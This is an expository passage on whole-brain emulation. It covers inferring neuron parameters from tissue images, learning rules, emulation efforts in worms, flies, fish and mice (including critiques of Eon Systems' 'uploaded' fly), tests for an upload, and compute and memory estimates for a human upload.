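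Recording living neurons would help narrow the choices. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* cites theoretical work in which recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to identify the right activity for a given wiring diagram. Someone planning to be uploaded could perhaps have such recordings made in advance, though even a small subset of a human brain's neurons could be far more than implanted electrodes can reach.

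### Translating structure into activity

Electron microscope images give clues to some of the missing settings. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on mouse cortex that combined electrical recording with electron microscopy and found that larger synapses are reliably stronger. In flies, software can often use such images to identify which chemical a synapse releases. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some are silent.

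Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose training an AI system to do the whole translation from images of brain tissue to the numbers a simulator needs. They call it an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler". Ultrastructure is the fine detail of tissue, visible only at very high magnification. The input would be images showing the wiring, the shapes of the cells and the positions of many kinds of molecule, along with notes on the tissue's condition. The output would include the conductances in each part of a neuron and the strength, timing and plasticity of each synapse. The system would give each as a range of likely values, because the images will rarely determine a single one.

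To train the software, researchers would disturb a piece of living tissue in controlled ways with light, drugs or electrodes, and record how its synapses and cells respond. They would then preserve the same piece and image it. With enough pairs of recordings and images, the software could learn which visible features go with which responses. Kording and colleagues think useful training would probably take pairs from hundreds of classes of synapses and cells, each disturbed in several ways.

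This plan avoids recording a whole human brain, because the training needs recordings only from components. A trained compiler could then work on any brain imaged in the same way. Imaging is also getting cheaper much faster than recording is improving. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

But the matched data did not exist when the proposal came out in March 2026. The best-known paired dataset, from mouse visual cortex, combines wiring with activity but lacks the molecular detail. The whole-brain fly connectome also lacks it. Kording and colleagues compare the situation with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, which depended on a large, standardised collection of known structures. Building an equivalent for neurons would be slow and expensive, with little reward for a single laboratory, so they want a dedicated institute or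 company to do it.

They suggest testing the compiler first on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers can measure both its input (light) and its output (spikes), and its cell types are well known. The compiler would have to predict responses that were not in its training data, including responses to new drugs or stimulation. They write that "the program fails" if the compiler cannot do this in the retina.

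Success in the retina would leave several problems for uploading. The cortex is more varied than the retina, and a translation learned from mice might not hold for humans. Cells switch proteins on and off with small chemical tags, so counting a protein does not show whether it is working. Current antibodies may be unable to detect some of those tags, and some may vanish after death. A compiler could also predict how a drug affects a circuit, one of its main intended uses, and still give ranges too wide to recover what one person remembers.

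### Learning

Even if a model had every setting right at the moment of death, it would be incomplete if its synapses never changed. It might respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, and it could draw on old memories, but it could not learn anything new or remember a conversation the next day.

Synapses change on several timescales. Repeated firing can weaken or strengthen a synapse for a few seconds, and simple equations describe this fairly well. One treats the synapse as a tank that empties with use and then refills. Other changes persist for hours or days. Under the best-known rule for these, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't account for the effects of rapid bursts, so modellers have extended it to include groups of spikes or the flow of calcium into the cell.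 Neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks.

A mistake in these learning rules might not show at first. The upload would wake up with the right memories and manner, but learn from each experience slightly differently from the original. Long-term drug use offers a rough comparison. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion, yet the people taking them remain recognisably themselves. An upload with slightly wrong rules might likewise change in temperament and ability to learn. The comparison is imperfect, since these drugs also affect how neurons fire from moment to moment. A faulty rule could also have worse effects than any drug. Unless something holds them back, the most basic learning rules make synapses grow without limit, which could push a model into states that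 no living brain reaches.

The rules are hard to measure. Because detailed imaging destroys the tissue, researchers can see a synapse before or after learning, but not both. They can follow neurons in slices or dishes, but the conditions there are artificial, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely can't track changes in the shape of neurons reliably. Researchers can instead grow many similar neurons, stimulate them identically and preserve them at different times. But neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, and nobody knows how many combinations of cell type, chemical state and input the experiments would have to cover. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion.

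People probably share most learning rules. If so, researchers could work them out once and use them for everyone, with adjustments for genetic differences, whereas they would need to scan the wiring separately for each upload.

### How much detail is enough?

People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, which suggests that a brain does not need every part to be exact. Long-term memories also survive surgical cooling, so an upload would not need a record of which neurons were firing at the moment of death.

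Neither fact shows that wiring alone is enough. The cooled patients keep all their receptors and ion channels along with their connections. An injury leaves the surviving tissue unchanged and able to adapt. A simplified model would be slightly wrong everywhere, and it could not adapt if its synapses were fixed.

Random errors in estimates of synapse strength may partly cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from 1,000 synapses of similar strength, and each estimate is off by a random 30 per cent or so. The total will be off by about 30 ÷ √1,000, or 1 per cent. But if a faulty stain makes every synapse look 10 per cent too strong, the total will also be 10 per cent too high. Kording and colleagues note that artificial neural networks still work when engineers store their numbers with less precision, but say it is unknown whether brains would tolerate similar imprecision.

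The case for more detail starts with neuromodulators, which include hundreds of neuropeptides (small, slow-acting signalling proteins). Sensors exist for only a few of the brain's signalling chemicals. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects, and in humans the neuropeptide oxytocin affects bonding between mothers and newborns. Hormones from the rest of the body influence mood and drives, so an upload might need a simulated body chemistry to feel like itself. Zanichelli and colleagues also give the opposing view, that passing hormonal states are not part of a person's lasting identity and that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else.

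Part of the disagreement is about the goal. A model of a generic human mind could use average values for much of the chemistry. An upload has to reproduce the features that differ between people and store their memories, and a survey of 312 neuroscientists found no consensus on which features those are. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the question in worms, young zebrafish and flies by collecting as much detail as possible from the same animals and finding out which of those details a faithful model needs.

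### Reading a memory from a map

Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, has set a more direct test. It offers $100,000 to anyone who can "decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity" (Carboncopies Foundation, *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize*, 2025). A mouse's learned fear of a sound would be a suitable memory, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019). The foundation calls the evidence that wiring and synapse size hold memories compelling but "nowhere near sufficient", and cites a possible exception, a 2014 study in which cells of the cerebellum seemed to store a learned time interval internally.

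In a convincing attempt, one team might train each of ten mice to fear one of two tones, then preserve and map their brains. A second team, which does not know the training, would have to work out from the maps which tone each mouse feared. Guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

The prize was still on offer in late 2025, when the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired recorded a panel on the problem. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections* reports that the panel included connectomics researchers from Google, the Allen Institute and E11 Bio. They discussed how slowly proofreading goes and the lack of an agreed definition of a memory, let alone of a non-trivial memory. A win would be strong evidence that a map can hold at least one kind of memory, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the map might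 contain the memory in a form that nobody yet knows how to read.

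## How far have emulations of animal brains got?

Nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal, not even of a worm with 302 neurons, partly because researchers lack a full set of the necessary data for any species. They have mapped the fly's complete wiring but cannot record all its neurons at work. In young zebrafish they can record most of the neurons, but in late 2025 they were still correcting the wiring map. The table is ordered from smallest to largest brain volume and draws mainly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

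| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About 150 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished in 2025 | 70,000–80,000 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
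| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³, or less than 0.0001% | About 100 with one dense probe |

### The worm

The worm's wiring diagram came out in 1986, after about 15 years of work. It listed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions with muscles. The diagram was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals. Even between worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ.

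Models of how the worm moves go back to 1991. A 2005 project, Virtual C. elegans, simulated the worm's motor control but had to use machine learning to fill in biological values that nobody had measured. A more ambitious community project, OpenWorm, began in 2011. The paper *OpenWorm* describes how the project's members joined a mechanical model of the worm's body to a model of its neurons. The simulated neurons could make the body crawl but received no information back from it.

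BAAIWorm, from 2024, linked a simulated worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. The worm senses a chemical nearby and crawls towards it in realistic zigzags. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. When its developers removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the worm moved forward less well.

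Much of BAAIWorm's impressive detail is guesswork. Its developers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons and set the others by grouping them with similar cells. Software then adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. Many different settings can pass such a test, as Prinz and colleagues showed with their lobster models. BAAIWorm also has only one behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

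Better models would need better measurements. One of the largest sets of recordings followed about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, but took fewer than two readings a second. Each cell is hard to track because the worm's body bends constantly. Another team stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would predict, because some spread through chemicals released outside the synapses. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included neuropeptides.

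Another approach is to skip the biology and learn the patterns of activity directly, which produces a simulation rather than an emulation. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the rate at which extra data helped that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

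In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm C. elegans in turn to learn how it responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm is cheap to keep and its nervous system can easily be simulated on an ordinary computer, so the main obstacle is the lack of a large, coordinated programme to collect the data.

### A fly brain that responds to sugar

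In October 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The diagram maps over 50 million synapses in the brain of one seven-day-old female. Published neuron counts vary because the map grew between versions. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 127,978 neurons for an early version and 139,255 for a later one. Most of the cells missing from the early version were light sensors in the eyes.

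Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the early version into a running model. Every neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire rule with the same settings, resting at −52 millivolts and firing at −45. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team adjusted only the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Because that input fades before the membrane can fully respond, by their equations a single spike must arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

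The team then made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 responded strongly in all 100 runs with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 when the connection strengths were randomly shuffled. This is good evidence that the wiring matters, though the comparison somewhat favours the real map because the team had used the same sugar response to choose the strength of a synapse. Liu's study of the fly's smell circuits shows how much results can depend on whether each version is tuned separately.

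In a harder test, the team then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model had predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire and so extend the proboscis, and ten of them did make flies extend it. Four of the other 95 types also did, so the model was correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

When Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in 2026, it credited this brain model with predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy", according to a statement reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The figure probably comes from the 106 cell types. If so, it measures whether activating one kind of neuron triggers one movement, which is far narrower than motor behaviour in general. Only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in real flies, so answering "no effect" every time would have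 scored 87 per cent. The model did find ten of those 14, all of which that strategy would have missed.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the 106 cell types, 84 per cent were correct. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also correctly predicted that, in the circuit for cleaning the antennae, one group of touch neurons would barely activate a cell it connects to directly.

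Every neuron in the model stays silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no input does nothing. In a living brain, inhibition can work by quieting cells that are already active, and the model failed to identify the role of a neuron that may work this way. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, along with learning and hunger. Shiu and colleagues accept that it will do badly on circuits where any of these things matter, and they do not expect its exact firing rates to be right.

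### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself and eating a piece of banana. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

A few days later the company explained how the fly worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected existing models of the fly's brain and body. The brain was the one from Shiu and colleagues. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and came from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two models exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

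1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how activity spreads.
3. The software reads a handful of descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the body. Activity in one of them means "walk forward", for instance, and activity in two others steers.
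4. Separate controllers, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

Eon Systems compares this arrangement to driving a car: someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel and pedals can predict a lot about the car's movement without modelling the engine. But the company acknowledges that a real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It also added a separate model of the fly's visual system, but calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The company says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

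Most of the criticism was about the word "uploaded". In Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Zeleznikow-Johnston points out that the brain model only triggers a controller that can already produce walking. Eon's model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of our spinal cord, which turns commands into leg movements. A short script that told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video.

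Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each step. If so, the fly's choices reveal little about how it makes them. The foundation also notes that the flickering neurons in the video came from the visual model. Its developers trained that model to detect motion, using a template based on many repeats of the same small circuit, so it did not reproduce any particular fly's visual system.

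Andregg replied that uploading is not a "binary concept" and comes in levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that the 2024 brain model would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses real wiring. Shiu, more cautious than his chief executive, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

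The critics are right to object to the word "upload". Andregg's idea of levels is reasonable, and Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder has several, but an upload has to be a copy of a particular individual. Nobody tested whether Eon's fly resembled the female whose brain supplied the wiring. The evidence for the brain model comes from the 2024 experiments, and the video adds little to it. One useful test would be to run the same body with shuffled wiring and see whether the fly still found its food. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that the company had not released the part that joins the brain to the body. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that it was therefore unclear whether the model did any better than a random network.

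### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, that made the same point with an experiment. The team's model has a worm's wiring and a fly's body, and it walks like a fly.

The team fed signals from 148 sensors in the virtual fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixing them at random. Activity then spread through the worm's network of 302 neurons. An artificial neural network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies.

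The walking is realistic down to the angles of the joints. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. All the learning took place in the artificial network that drives the legs. Brunton and her colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring equally well. They deliberately built a model that they call scientifically meaningless.

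The sphinx shows that lifelike behaviour is very weak evidence for a brain model if a trained system stands between the model and the muscles, because the more that system can learn, the less the model has to do. It does not show that Eon's fly works in the same way. Eon linked its model to the body through neurons with known roles, such as steering, whereas the sphinx's connections were arbitrary.

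The same caution applies when the wiring comes from the right species. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain as the fixed structure of a controller for a virtual fly's body. Because the controller learns from training, good walking would not by itself show that it produces walking the way a fly's brain does. Comparing it with a scrambled network given the same training would at least show whether the wiring helped.

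### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon's model lacks a nerve cord, but in June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports that, according to the mapping team's analysis, local circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many of the fly's behaviours. A model of the brain alone would therefore lack much of the circuitry that produces behaviour.

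A map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September, from the Janelia Research Campus, a group at Cambridge and Google Research. According to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026), it covers every neuron in the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord. Janelia puts the total at more than 166,000 neurons.

Within days, programmers were using the male map to play video games. In Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), one developer describes connecting it to the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. Damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as a learning signal. Another developer connected the map to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

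The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most such projects whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said it had overlearned a single track and could not play others. It barely used what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by training, so the original wiring contributed little. This is the sphinx's problem again. Mineault still enjoys the projects and thinks some real science may come out of them.

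He is more hopeful about the map itself. With the nerve cord included, modellers can in principle follow a signal from the fly's senses to the neurons that move its legs, without a pre-trained walking program in between. But he says getting this to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Fish, mice and human tissue

The zebrafish larva could become the best animal for testing whether wiring predicts activity, because its brain is transparent. For a dataset called ZAPBench, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes of light and other scenes. They then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Modellers could then simulate the brain from its connectome and check the simulation against the activity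 recorded in the same fish.

Fish models so far either use real wiring or cover much of the brain, but not both. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem, which contains a circuit that holds the eyes steady. Their simple model, based on this wiring, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. The ZAPBench team used no wiring data and trained an AI system to predict the whole brain's activity from video of that activity. The system had trouble forecasting far ahead, and also training it on two other fish did not help.

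Another group built a virtual fish larva, and then a swimming robot, that could hold its position in flowing water by sight alone. They based the control system on recordings from real fish, but each unit represents a whole population of neurons. Like Eon's fly, the larva and the robot behave convincingly even though their control system models far less than a whole brain.

For mice and rats, researchers have mostly modelled pieces of the brain. The largest effort of this kind, the Blue Brain Project, modelled rats. Its biggest recent release has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in 36 cubic millimetres of cortex. The team had no map of that tissue, so it placed neurons according to average densities, connected them where their branches came close to each other, and removed the excess connections. The model's activity resembled recordings from living animals, but the model does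 not copy the cortex of any individual rat.

Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and trained an AI system on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It could predict how those neurons would respond to new films, and after some retraining it worked for other mice. This model captures features of individual animals that the Blue Brain model lacks, but it uses no wiring data and was not built to copy the brain's mechanism. A mouse emulation would need to capture both the individual features and the mechanism, for a brain with about 17 times as many neurons as the Blue Brain model.

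Research on living human neurons is still a long way from brain emulation. When surgeons remove brain tissue to treat a patient, researchers can keep slices of it alive and study how the cells respond to electrical currents and drugs. During operations, fine probes have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. These measurements could help set the properties of human neurons in a future model. The largest human-scale models so far, such as a Japanese simulation of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, use statistical rules to connect their neurons. They were built mainly to test whether a supercomputer could run a model that large.

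### Tests for a real animal upload

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether an animal upload has succeeded. Eon says it is drafting a framework for measuring fidelity, and the Carboncopies Foundation is developing a public challenge. Their dispute suggests several tests. The fly is the obvious animal to start with, because individual worms are too alike for a strong test of individuality and the map of the mouse brain is years away.

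The activity inside the model should match that of a living fly. Flies have an internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns, and the Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly has the same compass. The model's responses should also depend on its internal state. Hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed ones do, and a model without hunger could not reproduce this difference.

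Experimenters should be able to interfere with the model and get the same result as in the animal. Shiu and colleagues did this by silencing neurons in their model and then in living flies. A stricter test would cover behaviours not used to build or tune the model, and situations the fly had never met. Preserving Hope adds that an upload should be able to keep running indefinitely. The same body with scrambled wiring should fail these tests; if it passes, the body rather than the wiring may be producing the behaviour.

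A model of a generic fly could pass all of these tests, so an upload would also have to resemble the fly it came from. Researchers could check this because even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. They could measure the habits of five such flies, scan their brains and run a model of each. Someone who doesn't know which model came from which fly would then try to match them. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair them, so guessing would get all five right less than 1 per cent of the time.

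The test would depend on details that vary from fly to fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the 2024 map with an earlier partial map from another fly. Connections of more than ten synapses were usually present in both, but connection strengths varied surprisingly widely. The most common type of cell in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other.

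Memory is the most demanding test. Male flies remember being rejected by a female and change how they court afterwards. An upload of a rejected male should therefore court differently from an upload of his inexperienced brother, even if the modellers don't know which is which. Both uploads should also be able to learn from a new rejection. The 2024 brain model could not do so, because its synapses never change.

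## How much computing would an uploaded person need, and could they think faster than us?

A single modern graphics chip can run a simple model of a whole fly brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and an upload would need enough detail to keep a person's memories and go on learning. On today's hardware, one upload running in real time would probably occupy tens of thousands of AI chips, mostly to hold its synapses in memory.

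### Counting the operations

Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a brain model, the simplest estimate is

synapses × updates per second × operations per update.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a figure of 170 trillion synapses. Ion channels can open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so detailed models usually advance in steps of that length, or 10,000 steps a second. A model synapse that weakens with heavy use and then recovers takes about 8 operations per step. That gives

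1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second.

The neurons add only about 2 per cent, even with five compartments each and Hodgkin–Huxley equations for their ion channels. This is the more detailed of two scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues worked out; the other uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A highly detailed model could have hundreds of compartments per neuron, so neither scenario is an upper limit. Both also leave out neuromodulators and long-term plasticity.

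Sandberg and Bostrom did similar sums in their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at many levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Items × steps a second × operations | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 × 10^2 × 1 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10 | 10^18 as printed; the factors give 10^19 |
| Neurons in compartments | 10^15 × 10^4 × 10^3 | 10^22 |
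| Proteins | 10^19 × 10^4 × 10^3 | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes and their locations | 10^21 × 10^6 × 10^3 | 10^30 |

The 2025 model needs far less computing than the estimate in the third row, mainly because it divides each neuron into five compartments, while the roadmap assumed about 10,000. Nobody has since settled which row is right, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

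*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 seemed plausible, and Carlsmith put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10 per cent. However, these estimates are for software that need not copy anyone's brain, whereas an upload has to preserve a particular person's synapses, even if that is inefficient.

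Even so, a 14,000-fold gap suggests that much of the detailed model's computation is unnecessary. Carlsmith's figure works out to about 6 operations a second per synapse, compared with 80,000 in the detailed model. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a given synapse has no spike to transmit in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far the synapse has recovered since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so all the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second. The total falls more than fortyfold, to about 3.2 × 10^17, most of it now for the neurons, which still update at every step.

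Event-driven programs, which compute only when a spike arrives, could reduce the computing needed to simulate a brain, because most of the work is in the synapses and each synapse is idle nearly all the time. Sandberg and Bostrom expected little benefit because the neuron itself is rarely idle. A neuron with 10,000 synapses whose partners each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of a few orders of magnitude at best. They caution that most simulation software doesn't yet support the method well, and that keeping track of events could cancel the gains in a dense, busy network.

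An upload would also need a body and surroundings, but simulating these would take much less computing than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which about ten current AI chips could supply.

### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Nvidia's H100, the AI chip used as the unit here, can do about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second. Its advertised speed is much higher, but that speed depends on circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, which suit AI models and are little use for simulating scattered spikes. Counting only arithmetic, the event-driven model would need about 4,800 H100s, and the version that updates every synapse at every step would need about 210,000.

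Before a chip can update a synapse, though, it has to fetch the synapse's data from memory. Suppose each synapse takes up 16 bytes. Reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving

1.7 × 10^14 × 16 × 10,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second.

An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, so this would take 9 million chips, over forty times as many as the arithmetic requires. Event-driven updating would also reduce this number, in theory to about 3,600 if each spike moves 64 bytes at each synapse it reaches. But the data for those synapses is scattered across memory, and chips read scattered data much more slowly. At 10 to 30 per cent of full reading speed, the model would need 12,000 to 36,000 chips.

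For decades, computers' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster over a decade, memory about 10 times and links about 5 times.

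The links matter because neurons on one chip have to send spikes to neurons on thousands of others. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a simulation the size of a human brain. The average message was only 357 bytes, but network links usually need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. The program ran as many parallel copies, each of which sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. *OACM* (2026) describes processors often sitting idle while they wait for the rest to catch up, and presents a way to reduce these delays.

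### How many chips for one person?

At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Simulating long-term learning roughly doubles this, because each synapse also needs a record of its recent activity. Storing some numbers less precisely saves part of the increase, so a reasonable total is 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much data would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

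A more optimistic estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, but most of that range depends on compressing the model. Forty thousand chips hold 3.2 petabytes, 20,000 hold 1.6 and 10,000 hold 0.8. If the model starts at 3.5 petabytes, fitting it onto 20,000 chips means removing more than half of the data, and fitting it onto 10,000 means removing more than three-quarters.

The most obvious way to reduce the computing needed is to delete the weakest synapses, since a minority of strong ones may have most of the influence on when neurons fire. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after its weak synapses are deleted. Deleting them is also riskier for an upload than for a model of a generic brain, because some of the person's memories might depend on many weak synapses acting together.

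Another memory-saving method works only for models that aren't copies of anyone. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. His program regenerated the connections from a rule whenever it needed them, instead of storing them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. In tests on under 1 per cent of the brain's regions, Feng and colleagues combined a modern version of this method with a more compact index and cut memory use to about a fifth. This is possible because the simulated synapses were random to begin with. A real person's synapses follow no known formula, so the computer has to store them.

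Using cheaper memory is more promising. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 of their supercomputer's nodes (its separate computers) to fit the whole-brain model. These nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, and nearly nine-tenths of it is ordinary memory, not the expensive, fast kind that an H100 uses. An upload's rarely used synapses might also be stored in ordinary memory, though the upload would run somewhat slower.

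Engineers could also build chips designed to run uploaded minds. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain's design, compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but it would take about 1,300 to have as many synapses. More realistic neuron models are also hard to adapt to these chips because their voltages keep changing between spikes.

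### Simulations at human scale

*A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) describes a simulation of 10 billion neurons on 2,000 graphics chips and predicts that a whole human brain would need tens of thousands. The Fudan team soon simulated a network that size on 14,012 chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that one second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The second result is the source of the usual figure of 1/120 of real time. The firing rate more than quadrupled but the computing time less than doubled, which means that much of the computation does not depend on spikes.

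The simulation by Feng and colleagues, from September 2026, has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Fudan's and a tenth as many as Izhikevich's. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The main calculation took a little under 50 minutes, but the team does not say how much brain time that covered, so Fudan's is still the best published speed at this scale. The program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak, so most of the arithmetic capacity that an estimate based on operations would count went unused.

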